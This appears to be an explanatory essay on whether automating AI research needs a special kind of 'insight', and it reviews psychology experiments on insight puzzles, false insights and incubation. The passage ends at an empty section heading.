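# Does Automating AI Research Require Insight That Current Systems Lack?

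## The question and the argument behind it

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems, with little or no human involvement. AI companies already hand over much of their programming to AI. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May, its language model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. If AI systems could also do the rest of the work, they could design their own successors, which could speed up AI progress sharply. A common objection is that this will not happen soon because research depends on insight, which current systems cannot produce. The strength of this objection depends on which of several meanings of "insight" is used.

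### The steps of a research project

Muon, an optimizer from October 2024, is an example of a small research project. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, based on its errors. Muon came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

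Someone first has to choose a question. Training time depends on the data, the network design, the hardware code and the optimizer, and effort spent on one can't go to the others. To automate this step, a system would have to decide to work on the optimizer without a person suggesting it. The researcher then needs an idea. The usual update to a matrix of weights makes large changes in a few directions and hardly any in the rest. The Muon optimizer replaces this update with a related matrix that makes about equal changes in all directions, which a short series of matrix multiplications can approximate with little compute. An automated system would have to propose this, or something as good, without finding it in an existing paper.

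Then the researcher designs the experiment. A new optimizer can look good because the old one had poor settings, so the comparison needs a well-tuned baseline, the same data and a fixed target. The contest supplied the target, but in most research the system would have to choose one. Next, the researcher writes and runs the code. Automation is easiest to define at this step, where the system would write working software from a description in words, then monitor, repair and restart the run itself. The researcher then judges whether the 24.9 minutes is due to the idea or to luck, a bug or an effect specific to small models. Finally, the researcher decides whether to drop the idea, refine it, or use far more computing power to test it in a large model. A system that automated this last step would commit that computing power on its own judgment.

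Automation comes in degrees. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a human supervises and approves. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective.

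To automate a whole project, a system must connect the steps as well as score a 5 on every task. For instance, it must recognize from the results that the question was a poor one and go back to choose another. AI could also take over most of the working hours and still leave vital steps to humans. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their descriptions of their work suggested that planning and forming hypotheses were vital but quick, while coding and debugging took up most of the time. If humans still do the choosing and judging, and this takes a tenth of the time on a project, then doing everything else instantly makes the project at most ten times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the same limit at OpenAI, where tasks that resist automation could constrain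 progress as they fill more of the researchers' workload.

Those remaining tasks call for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing when no rule settles the choice. Anthropic also includes a sense of which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Taste is hard to test, and most experiments on research agents (language models with tools that plan, code, run and interpret experiments over many steps) use scored tasks, which an automatic test can grade. The speedrun is one, because a clock and an error threshold decide who has won. In an open-ended task, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that agents have no score to guide them in choosing candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognizing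 that they should start over. In their trial, agents did all the engineering for two open-ended projects but made little progress on the research questions. Scored tasks can still reward original ideas, as the speedrun did with Muon.

### Three meanings of insight

Psychologists have no single definition of insight. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) sorts the definitions into those about a mental process, a type of puzzle or a feeling. The process, the feeling and the idea that results all matter for arguments about AI. Laboratory puzzles rarely test the resulting idea, because the experimenter already knows the answer.

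"Insight" can refer to a process, a feeling or a product. The process is restructuring, a change in how a problem is represented that makes a solution reachable. The feeling is the aha experience, in which a solution seems to have arrived suddenly and to be obviously right. The product is a new idea, meaning a method or hypothesis not already in the relevant literature, however someone reached it.

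A puzzle that Webb and colleagues discuss shows how the three differ. The water lilies on a lake double in area every day, and on day 60 they cover the lake completely. On which day do they cover half of it? Many people focus on "60" and "half" and answer 30, or start calculating from day 1. Psychologists call this fixation, which means persisting with a wrong approach because it comes to mind most easily. Some solvers then reach an impasse, where they can't think of anything else to try. Working backward from the full lake gives the answer at once, day 59.

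Restructuring a problem, having an aha experience and producing a new idea can each happen without the other two. A student who works backward because her teacher suggests it has restructured the puzzle, but she may feel nothing sudden, and her answer is already in puzzle books. Another student who sees "30" in a flash and is certain of it has had an aha experience without restructuring anything, and he is wrong. If nobody had ever solved the puzzle, a clerk could produce a new idea step by step, by filling in a table of sixty rows, noticing that the lake is half covered one day before it is full, and publishing the rule. In one study that Webb and colleagues cite, people who solved classic insight puzzles correctly reported an aha experience only 51.9% of the time.

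Automated research depends directly on new ideas. A machine doesn't need to feel anything, and restructuring matters only if the machine can't produce the ideas that research needs without it.

Incubation and remote association are two supposed routes to new ideas. Incubation is a period in which a person sets a problem aside before returning to it. A remote association is a link between concepts that are rarely connected in memory or text. Psychologists test for such links with puzzles that ask for a word that combines with several others, as "sweet" does with "potato", "tooth" and "heart".

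### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the objection to early automation runs as follows:

1. Progress in AI depends on new ideas of a special kind, which change how researchers conceive of a problem.
2. A distinct mental process produces these ideas.
3. Current AI systems lack that process or any equivalent.
4. More search, more trials and more computing power cannot replace it.

If all four hold, full automation of AI research must wait for a further breakthrough.

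The usual examples of such ideas in AI are the transformer, which is the network design behind current frontier models, and the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes paradigm shifts in science generally as leaps of reframing, for which the data often existed before the theory. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), from the policy research organization RAND, proposes a practical test in which an AI would have to offer a conceptual idea that people could understand and build on once they had heard it in words.

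Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives the fullest defense of the claims that insight involves a special process and that machines lack it. His position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) distinguishes three forms of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case to obtain a result. Induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction invents a case, or a new rule, to explain a surprising result, and Zahavy argues that general relativity required it. When Einstein began, Newton's theory of gravity faced no crisis. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. Induction therefore had almost no error to reduce, and deduction could not supply the axioms because it starts from them. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a box accelerating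 through deep space, who would feel the acceleration exactly as if it were gravity.

Zahavy concludes that language models cannot make this "jump" because they manipulate the language of physics without any simulated experience of the physical world. He does not think search solves the problem either. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates variants of a program and keeps those that score best, so it needs a score to improve, which Einstein did not have.

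This reasoning transfers poorly to machine learning, where error signals are plentiful. Muon, for example, could be tested against a time of 31.4 minutes. Zahavy tailors his proposal to the physical sciences, although he believes that every field needs some form of jump. He also describes Einstein's work from 1913 to 1915 as a grueling search for the right mathematics, and thinks modern AI could plausibly carry out that kind of search. A defender of the objection can reply that AI research has no score for its most important choices, which are what to measure and which problem to work on.

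Another view, roughly that of the writer Gwern, is that current systems do lack something but search can make up for it. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern suggests that language models may produce few breakthroughs because they stop learning after training and have no background thinking, which might be why setting a problem aside helps people solve it. As a substitute, the essay proposes drawing two concepts at random, asking a model to find a link between them, and having a second model discard the dull results. Almost every pair would be useless. Gwern guesses that the extra search could cost up to about twenty times as much as ordinary use, which would make the missing process expensive but possible to imitate.

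The claim that machines lack insight has also had to narrow. In 2025, Abram Demski opened a forum debate about Cole Wyeth's claim that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. By August 2026, the evaluation group METR had reported in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that language models had made novel discoveries across many domains, with a sharp acceleration in finding software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no dramatic change in finding optimizations. The objection therefore has to rest on a special class of ideas. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a 2025 survey, describes combining or exploring known concepts as increasingly within reach and transformational discovery as elusive. That position is coherent, but it needs a criterion for transformational discovery that is fixed in advance.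 Otherwise a critic can reclassify each new AI discovery as mere recombination, and no evidence could count against the premise.

Even some people who expect automation soon take the argument seriously. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave automation a better-than-even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but he regarded the evidence for paradigm-shifting contributions by AI as thin. He did not expect full automation in 2027 because he thought AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. Clark responded to the argument by weakening its first premise. He argued that transformative ideas are rare, and that between them the field advances by scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If automation does not arrive by the end of 2028, however, he would infer that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human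 invention could repair, which is close to the argument's conclusion.

### The rival view

Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, denied that discovery needs a process of its own. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he held that scientists, like chess players and physicians, search a space of possibilities using rules of thumb to pick out the more promising moves. On this account, "insight" is just recognition. A person with enough stored knowledge meets a cue, and the relevant knowledge comes to mind. The aha experience often follows a surprise, which only someone with well-informed expectations can have.

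In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), Simon cited the program BACON, which recovered a dozen or more historical laws from the data their discoverers had used. He also cited an experiment that gave fourteen college students the unlabeled numbers behind Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Four of the students found the law. More recently, a participant in the debate that Demski opened gave a version of the same view, saying that mathematicians think up several half-formed generalizations, reject most of them, and sometimes notice a useful trick in the last one that failed.

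*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) objects that this work addresses only the easy part, solving a well-posed problem, and not the framing of it. BACON received columns of numbers that somebody had already thought worth measuring. Simon's answer was that people also search for problems and for ways of representing them, by the same means they use to solve them. He had less evidence for this part of the theory. His own career began in 1935, when he was surprised to see that officials in Milwaukee did not divide a recreation budget as economic theory prescribed. He admitted in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that he and his colleagues had not yet investigated what a program would need to make that discovery.

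### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Relevant evidence | What would count against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress depends on special new ideas | The record of past advances in AI methods | Most gains came from scaling, tuning and small improvements |
| A distinct mental process produces them | Laboratory experiments; notebooks and letters behind discovery stories; observation of scientists at work | People reach the same solutions through ordinary stepwise work |
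| Current systems lack the process or an equivalent | Expert ratings of AI ideas; agents on open-ended tasks; AI proofs in mathematics | AI systems match human discoveries that were absent from their training data |
| Search and computing power cannot replace it | Agents on scored tasks; AI proofs in mathematics | More attempts keep yielding better results, including ideas that experts consider original |

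Evidence about people can weaken the argument more easily than support it. If ordinary search explains human discovery, there is no special process for machines to lack. Even if people do use a special process, machines might reach the same ideas in another way, as the clerk with the table did. Mathematics offers the clearest evidence about machines, because a computer can check a proof. But a mathematician has usually posed the problem beforehand, so a proof is better evidence of the power of search than of the ability to choose a question.

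## Laboratory experiments on insight

The second premise of the objection is that a distinct mental process produces the ideas research depends on. Psychologists have argued about a version of this claim for roughly a century, starting with the Gestalt psychologists, a German school whose members mostly studied perception. They knew that an ambiguous drawing, such as a wire-frame cube, can suddenly flip from one reading to another, and proposed that a solver's view of a problem can flip in the same way. Several puzzles that they and their contemporaries used are still standard.

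In the nine-dot problem, the solver must draw four straight lines through all the dots of a three-by-three grid without lifting the pencil. People tend to keep their lines inside the square, but the solution needs lines that run past its edge. Norman Maier hung two strings from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to tie a pair of pliers to one string and set it swinging. Karl Duncker asked people to fix a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box and tack it to the wall as a shelf. The pliers and the box both illustrate functional fixedness, a kind of fixation. *The irreconcilability of insight* describes it as overlooking an object's other features because of its conventional use.

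### Restructuring a matchstick equation

Stellan Ohlsson set out representational change theory in 1992, and Günther Knoblich and colleagues developed it in 1999. The theory describes what restructuring might consist of. It holds that past experience leads the solver to represent the problem in a way that contains no route to the solution. The solver can repair the representation by dropping an assumption the problem doesn't require (constraint relaxation) or by breaking a familiar unit into parts and recombining them (chunk decomposition).

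A single puzzle can require both. Ten matchsticks spell out a false equation in Roman numerals, and the solver must make it true by moving one stick:

IV = III − I

Most people begin with the numerals, because in school arithmetic the numbers vary and the operations stay the same. No change to the numerals alone works. The solver has to drop the assumption that the signs are fixed (constraint relaxation) and see the equals sign as two separate sticks (chunk decomposition). Moving one of those sticks onto the minus sign gives IV − III = I.

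According to the theory, some chunks are harder to break than others. VII is a loose chunk because each upright stick in it already means "one". X is a tight chunk because its two slanting sticks mean nothing separately. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave students one puzzle of each kind. The students solved the tight-chunk puzzle 48% of the time and the loose-chunk puzzle 33% of the time. The theory would suggest the reverse, but the two puzzles also differed in other ways.

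How much restructuring a puzzle needs depends on where the solver starts. A computer program that received the equation as a list of ten sticks would try moving the two in the equals sign along with all the others, and would have nothing to restructure. Changing the starting point helps people too. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (Macchi, Turco and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about three boxes, which hold two white balls, two black balls, and one of each. Every box has the wrong label, and the solver must work out the contents by drawing as few balls as possible. One ball from the box labeled "one white, one black" is enough. If it is white, that box must hold two white balls, and the contents of the other two boxes follow from their wrong labels. In the original wording, which introduces the balls first, 15% of people solved the puzzle. When the labels came first, 60%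 did.

### Ratings of closeness to a solution

Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search in which solvers compare their present position with the goal and prefer moves that shrink the difference. If he was right, solvers should often feel themselves getting closer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested this with "warmth" ratings in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. In their main experiment, students tried insight puzzles, including the one about water lilies, and problems from a high school algebra textbook, with about four minutes for each. Every 15 seconds, they marked a short line running from cold to hot to show how close they felt to the solution.

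Thirty-nine students gave usable ratings. On algebra problems, warmth rose gradually over the last minute before a correct answer, while on insight puzzles it stayed nearly flat until students found the answer. The two patterns overlapped, however. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference with a correlation that would equal 1 if every algebra problem showed a bigger rise than every insight puzzle, and 0 if there were no difference. It averaged 0.35, which means that algebra showed the steeper rise in about two-thirds of comparisons. In a smaller experiment that replaced algebra with multistep puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, the correlation averaged 0.26.

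The students also judged their own chances poorly. Before starting, they ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings predicted their results moderately well on algebra (a correlation of 0.40) but hardly at all on the insight puzzles (0.08). The students expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. A puzzle's difficulty for the group was a far better predictor of whether a given student would solve it (0.77).

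Flat ratings show that solvers can't see the answer coming. There are at least two explanations for this, both described in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024). In the first, the mind works on the problem unconsciously and delivers a finished answer. In the second, everything is conscious. Failed attempts supply information, and the solver eventually switches to a new representation from which the answer is only a step or two away. This would make the solution sudden without any special process. For example, someone who starts calculating the spread of the lilies from day 1 can't know that working backward will take one step.

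Comparing algebra problems with riddles is also a problem because they differ in difficulty, familiarity and the number of steps they need, and any of these could affect the ratings. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe, 2016) avoided this by using one type of problem and letting the solvers classify their own solutions. Fifty-one students watched 15-second videos of 32 magic tricks, up to three times each, and tried to work out how the magician did them. They rated their warmth along the way, stopped the video when they had an answer, and reported whether it had come with an aha experience.

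Aha solutions were correct 57% of the time and other solutions 37%, but warmth did not distinguish the two. On a 100-point scale, it rose by an average of 3 points before aha solutions and 0.3 points before the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surprisingly, warmth did not build up gradually before the ordinary solutions either. Hedne and colleagues suggest that, because people in the 1987 experiments could not answer until they felt sure, some of the gradual rise there may have come from solvers persuading themselves that a tentative answer was good enough.

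This failure to replicate is weak evidence, though. Each trick allowed only a few ratings, compared with as many as 40 per problem in 1987, and the analysis of warmth used only 50 aha solutions and 162 others. Moroshkina and colleagues describe later results as mixed, and at least one study of word puzzles found the original pattern. Researchers who track solvers' understanding directly, by asking repeatedly which parts of a problem matter most, have also disagreed about whether restructuring is sudden. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, consider the evidence that it is sudden inconclusive.

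### Evidence for a special process

Supporters of the special-process view hold that insight depends on unconscious restructuring, which differs in kind from step-by-step reasoning. They cite both the suddenness and the accuracy of insight solutions. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) found that solutions people attributed to insight were more accurate in every experiment. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports the figures as 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis, with 15 seconds per problem. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (Ellis, Robison and Brewer, 2021) found a larger gap in more than 400 people, with 63% of insight answers and 38% of analytic answers correct on remote-association puzzles.

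Salvi and colleagues explain the accuracy gap by proposing that an unconscious process produces an answer only if it finishes, while a person reasoning step by step can guess from partial work when time runs short. Consistent with this, when people worked analytically, more of their failures were wrong answers and fewer were timeouts. But if they are right, the gap is partly a product of the deadline, and it is weak evidence about which method would do better with a week to work and a chance to check the result. The all-or-nothing pattern also fits Simon's view that insight is recognition, since a word either comes to mind or doesn't. And Wiley and Miller point to studies in which aha experiences went with correct answers just as strongly on logic problems and abstract pattern tests, which should not need restructuring.

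Supporters also have some direct evidence of unconscious influences. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, participants who received useful hints that they could not report afterward were more likely to describe their correct solutions as insights. Macchi and colleagues looked for physical signs of unconscious work by measuring people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. Forty people who had failed to solve the three-box puzzle did simple arithmetic for eight minutes and then tried again. The pupils of the 11 who then succeeded had stayed wide during the arithmetic, while those of the others had gradually narrowed. This finding needs follow-up, because there were few solvers and the result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The solvers may also have been thinking about the puzzle deliberately.

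Brain imaging has found differences between solutions that people report as insight and those they report as analysis. This alone doesn't establish that insight is a separate way of solving problems, because two experiences that feel different should differ somewhere in the brain. Friedlander and Fine (2018), in *The Penny Drops*, discuss an imaging study of word puzzles that found large differences between immediate and delayed aha solutions, which complicates the idea that insight is a single process. Experiments have also tested whether changing brain activity changes performance. In *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, a weak current applied to a region on the right side of the brain did not significantly affect verbal insight. In an earlier experiment that Macchi and colleagues describe, people's pupils began to widen about half a second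 before an aha solution, but not before an analytic one. Their pupils also widened before wrong aha solutions, so the widening seems to accompany the feeling of insight rather than the discovery of a correct answer.

### Evidence for ordinary thinking

On the rival view, which psychologists call business-as-usual, people solve insight puzzles with the same memory, reasoning and trial and error they use on everything else. Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba made an early case for it in 1981 with the nine-dot problem. They told people to draw outside the square, and many still failed, so the assumption that lines must stay inside it was not the only obstacle. People still had to find the right four lines among the many now allowed.

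Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle can require more than an insight, so a hint that supplies the insight may not be enough to solve it. Metcalfe and Wiebe accepted this and picked puzzles that needed as little extra work as possible. The reply is fair, but it implies that the insight is only one part of a solution that also requires ordinary search.

Another criticism, from Friedlander and Fine, is that researchers long defined insight problems as the ones that require insight, and then took solving them as proof that insight had occurred. Many studies never asked whether solvers had had an aha experience. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that their own criterion was poorly defined. They had also felt free to leave out puzzles that earlier participants described as a grind, which may have sharpened the contrast with algebra. They proposed defining insight by the flat warmth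 pattern instead, but then the pattern could not serve as evidence about insight.

Webb and colleagues compared insight and non-insight problems in three experiments with about 400 students and found that they differed by degree. In the first experiment, students rated their aha experiences at 45 out of 100 on average for classic insight problems and 35 for supposedly non-insight ones. They reported nearly as much impasse on the non-insight problems (50) as on the insight problems (54). Students who felt more stuck were less likely to be correct, which doesn't suggest that an impasse is a productive step toward a solution. In the two later experiments, stronger aha experiences were associated with correct answers on both types of problem, though less strongly on non-insight problems.

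Researchers have also compared the processes by interfering with them. In an influential study, Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found that thinking aloud hurt performance on insight problems but not on others, as if words disrupted an unconscious process. Ken Gilhooly and colleagues objected that most of the insight problems had been spatial and most of the others verbal. When they separated the two factors, thinking aloud interfered more with spatial problems than with verbal ones, whether or not the problems required insight.

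Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin (2023), in *Insight problem solving is not that special*, built on this design. They gave 115 students verbal and spatial problems, both insight and non-insight. The students solved some in silence, some while repeatedly counting aloud from 2001 to 2005, and some while tapping a pattern on a keyboard. Counting occupies the inner speech that people use to keep track of a plan, and tapping takes up attention without using words. On verbal non-insight problems, scores fell by 29% with counting and 24% with tapping. Neither task significantly affected scores on verbal insight problems or on either type of spatial problem.

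The spatial non-insight problems weaken the case for a special process, which would have looked clear from the verbal problems alone, because they include standard examples of step-by-step search such as the Tower of Hanoi. Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin conclude that the important difference is between carrying out a familiar procedure and working out a new one. Students know from school how to approach a verbal logic problem, and that procedure takes up working memory, but they have no such procedure for the other three types. Each student solved at most two problems of each type under each condition, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

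Their other measurements support the same conclusion. Scores on a standard test of abstract reasoning predicted success about equally well on insight and non-insight problems. Skill at analogies mattered more for insight problems, where it explained a further 21% of the variation between students, compared with 5% for the others. The ability to list many unusual uses for an object, a common measure of creativity, added only about 2% in each case. Only 8% of the solutions that students attributed to insight followed a reported impasse. The classic sequence of getting stuck, restructuring the problem and seeing the answer did occur, but rarely, even on puzzles designed to produce it. Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin therefore still accept the special process, but as an exceptional route to a solution.

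Macchi and colleagues object that the business-as-usual view doesn't explain how people arrive at the new representation, because a failed attempt shows that something is wrong but not which assumption to drop. The special-process view has much the same problem, since calling the search unconscious doesn't explain how it finds the right change.

### False insights

The feeling of insight can come with a wrong answer, such as "30" in the lily puzzle, although people who treat insight as a special source of ideas often rely on that feeling. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) induced such false insights in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. They showed 150 people groups of related words, then gave them anagrams to solve. Some anagrams looked like a word that fitted the group but had a different solution. People gave a wrong answer with an aha experience on 35 to 39% of these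 misleading anagrams, compared with 6 to 9% of the others.

False insights are also hard to give up. After each magic trick, Hedne and colleagues showed participants four possible explanations, including the correct one. Participants whose own answer was wrong said they had chosen the option closest to it 63% of the time if their answer had come with an aha experience, and 51% of the time if it had not. Participants were on average more confident in aha solutions, but an individual's confidence did not reliably distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones.

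Even if the aha feeling doesn't reliably signal a correct answer, it might still signal that restructuring has taken place. Wiley and Miller tested this with 377 students and four puzzles that involved moving matchsticks or coins. The students described the first move they thought of, worked for up to three minutes, and rated how much any solution they found had felt like an aha moment. If the feeling comes from restructuring, ratings should be highest among students who started wrong and recovered, but they were highest among students whose first move was already correct. Those students also produced 218 of the 382 correct solutions, so more than half the successes on these "insight problems" showed no sign of a false start. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that their method would miss any restructuring that happened before a student reported a first move.

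They propose that people infer an aha experience from cues such as pleasure and speed. Moroshkina and colleagues found something similar with 160 people and picture-and-word puzzles. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty at first sight and again once they knew the answer. They had stronger aha experiences when the rating fell further. On this account, people have the feeling when a problem turns out to be easier than expected, which can happen for many reasons. People even report it when someone else tells them the answer.

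This affects how much weight to give scientists' accounts of their breakthroughs. In Drexel University's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, Carola Salvi, the lead author of the accuracy study, suggests that the common faith in insight could come from people reporting their successes and neglecting the insights that failed. Her results led her to defend that faith for short puzzles, where experimenters can check each insight against a known answer. Readers of a scientist's memoir have no similar way to check.

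### From short puzzles to long research

The experiments give good reason to think that restructuring is real and useful. In the three-box puzzle, changing how people represented the problem quadrupled the number who solved it. The experiments give much less reason to think that restructuring requires a process of its own. It may happen by degrees, and people often solve problems without any apparent need for it. Restructuring may also be common. A sentence such as "The old man the boats" makes readers reinterpret "man" as a verb. *Navigating the Garden Path* (Dygert and Jarosz, 2026) argues that recovering from such sentences and solving creative puzzles draw on a shared restructuring process. If that is right, the ability behind insight is part of ordinary language comprehension.

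These puzzles are very different from a research project, however. Metcalfe and Wiebe adopted Sternberg and Davidson's suggestion that small puzzles can model scientific insight, but did not test it. Someone designed each puzzle to mislead in a particular way, supplied all the necessary information and made sure that a solution existed. A researcher whose model trains badly has no guarantee that a fix exists, and may need new experiments to find the cause. A puzzle solver can usually check an answer in seconds, while a new training method may seem to work for weeks before it fails on a larger model. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, which the participants in these experiments did not.

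Most participants were students who spent a few minutes on unfamiliar riddles, whereas researchers bring years of knowledge to a problem and can leave it and return, which may itself help. Expertise could make restructuring less necessary, because an expert starts with a better representation, or more necessary, because long practice makes some assumptions harder to notice. Short puzzles given to novices can't show which effect is larger.

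Laboratory experiments also can't show how much the rare cases matter. If only 8% of the insights in a laboratory follow an impasse, the classic sequence contributes little to the average score. But science doesn't depend on average scores in the same way, and a defender of the objection can argue that a few such episodes account for most of the important discoveries. Testing that claim requires evidence about how those discoveries were made.

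## Laboratory experiments on incubation and remote association

Psychologists have also tested whether incubation, or taking a break from a problem, helps people solve it. If it does, the reason matters for automation. People may keep working on the problem unconsciously during the break, which current AI systems have no obvious way of doing. Or the break may just let them forget a wrong approach, in which case deleting text from an AI system's working record could have the same effect.

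### How much a break helps

In the standard incubation experiment, all participants work on a problem for a set time. One group then does an unrelated task for several minutes before returning to the problem, while a control group continues without a break. Both groups spend the same total time on the problem, which may be an insight puzzle with a single answer or a divergent thinking task, such as listing as many unusual uses for a brick as possible.

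Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled these experiments and found that breaks helped on average. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, gives the average effect across their 117 studies as d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a random person from the break group would outscore a random person from the control group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if breaks had no effect.

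A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a somewhat larger effect. It combined 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks and estimated d at 0.39, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.53. On the same reading, a person who had a break would do better than someone who had not about 61% of the time. Both averages could be too high if researchers tended not to publish experiments where breaks made no difference.

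The design also favors the break group because the groups have equal working time, so the break doesn't reduce the time spent on the problem. A researcher who spends an afternoon away from a problem loses an afternoon of work on it, and most of these experiments don't show whether a break would help more than the work it replaces.

Sio and Ormerod found that incubation helped more on divergent tasks (d of about 0.65) than on verbal or visual insight puzzles. This fits poorly with the idea that incubation works mainly by restructuring the problem, since someone can list more uses for a brick without changing how they see the task. Sio and Ormerod also found that people gained more from a break if they had worked longer before it, and less if they spent it on a demanding task. On verbal insight puzzles, an easy filler task helped more than rest. Liu and colleagues, however, found no reliable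 difference between easy and demanding fillers. In their analysis, the effect depended on the kind of cues people received.

### Four explanations

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a break might help. Four of them make different predictions:

| Explanation | What happens during the break | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious work | People keep combining ideas without being aware of it | A break helps even before people start on the problem; a filler task that uses the same abilities reduces the benefit |
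| Forgetting | A wrong approach comes to mind less easily | A break mainly helps people who are fixated; a similar filler task helps more, because it interferes with their memory of the wrong approach |
| Chance cues | Something people see or hear suggests the answer | A break helps when it contains relevant hints |
| Unnoticed conscious work | People secretly think about the problem during the filler task | They do worse on the filler task |

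The last explanation is the simplest, and would mean that incubation is just extra working time. Gilhooly and colleagues tested it by comparing how well people did a filler task during a break with how well others did the same task on its own. The fillers were anagrams and mental rotation (imagining how a shape would look if it turned). People did no worse on them during a break, and in a later experiment they did significantly better on mental rotation. The researchers also found that people who neglected the filler did no better on the main problem afterward. Gilhooly concludes that these results rule out unnoticed conscious work. That seems fair for breaks of a few minutes in a laboratory, but a scientist who sets a problem aside for a month will almost certainly think about it now and then.

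The evidence that breaks help through forgetting comes mainly from experiments that deliberately misled people. Steven Smith gave people word problems with helpful or misleading clues. Those who failed took breaks of different lengths, then tried to recall the clues and solve the problems. People who had received misleading clues were more likely to succeed if they had forgotten them, and longer breaks led to more forgetting. In a large online experiment with anagrams and three-word puzzles, breaks helped only if people had first received misleading clues.

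Incubation may not require forgetting. Gilhooly describes an experiment by Eliaz Segal in which people had to find the combined area of a square and a parallelogram that overlapped it. The problem becomes easy once the solver sees the figure as two right-angled triangles, which slide together to form a rectangle. People worked until they felt stuck, then took a break of 4 or 12 minutes, during which they did a crossword or browsed newspapers. The break helped, but neither its length nor the activity made a difference. Segal concluded that people only needed to take their attention off the problem to get a fresh start.

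The best evidence for unconscious work comes from experiments on "immediate incubation", in which people read the instructions, do a filler task and only then start on the problem. Gilhooly and colleagues found that this kind of break helped people think of unusual uses for objects, and that it helped more than a break taken partway through. Forgetting or a fresh start can't easily explain this benefit, because people who haven't started have had little chance to become fixated.

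They also varied how similar the filler was to the main task. People did better after the less similar filler, which was mental rotation when the main task was verbal and anagrams when it was spatial. Unconscious work predicts this pattern, because a similar filler would compete for the same mental resources. Forgetting predicts the reverse. Fatigue from the main task can't explain the result, because in this experiment the break came before people started working on it.

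This evidence warrants caution for two reasons. First, Sio and Ormerod found that longer preparation increased the benefit of a break, whereas Gilhooly's result implies that no preparation is best. Gilhooly suggests that early work creates fixation, which people must forget before unconscious work can help them. This reconciles his own two results with each other, but not with Sio and Ormerod's meta-analysis. Second, he cites a meta-analysis of 92 studies in which a period of distraction improved decisions, but in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues did not find that effect in a large replication.

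Chance cues are harder to assess because laboratory filler tasks usually contain nothing relevant to the problem. Such cues therefore can't explain much of the average effect, but they could matter more in ordinary life. In 1987, Ilan Yaniv and David Meyer gave people definitions of rare words. When people couldn't recall a word but felt that they knew it, they were later quicker to recognize it as a real word. A failed search seems to make the answer easier to notice later. A scientist who has failed to solve a problem might notice a useful fact in a lecture on another subject.

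More than one explanation could be correct. A misled person may need to forget what misled them, while a person listing uses for a brick may benefit from associations that form without effort. The experimental evidence for forgetting is strongest for puzzles with a single answer, and the evidence for unconscious work is strongest for tasks that reward a variety of ideas.

### What unconscious work could consist of

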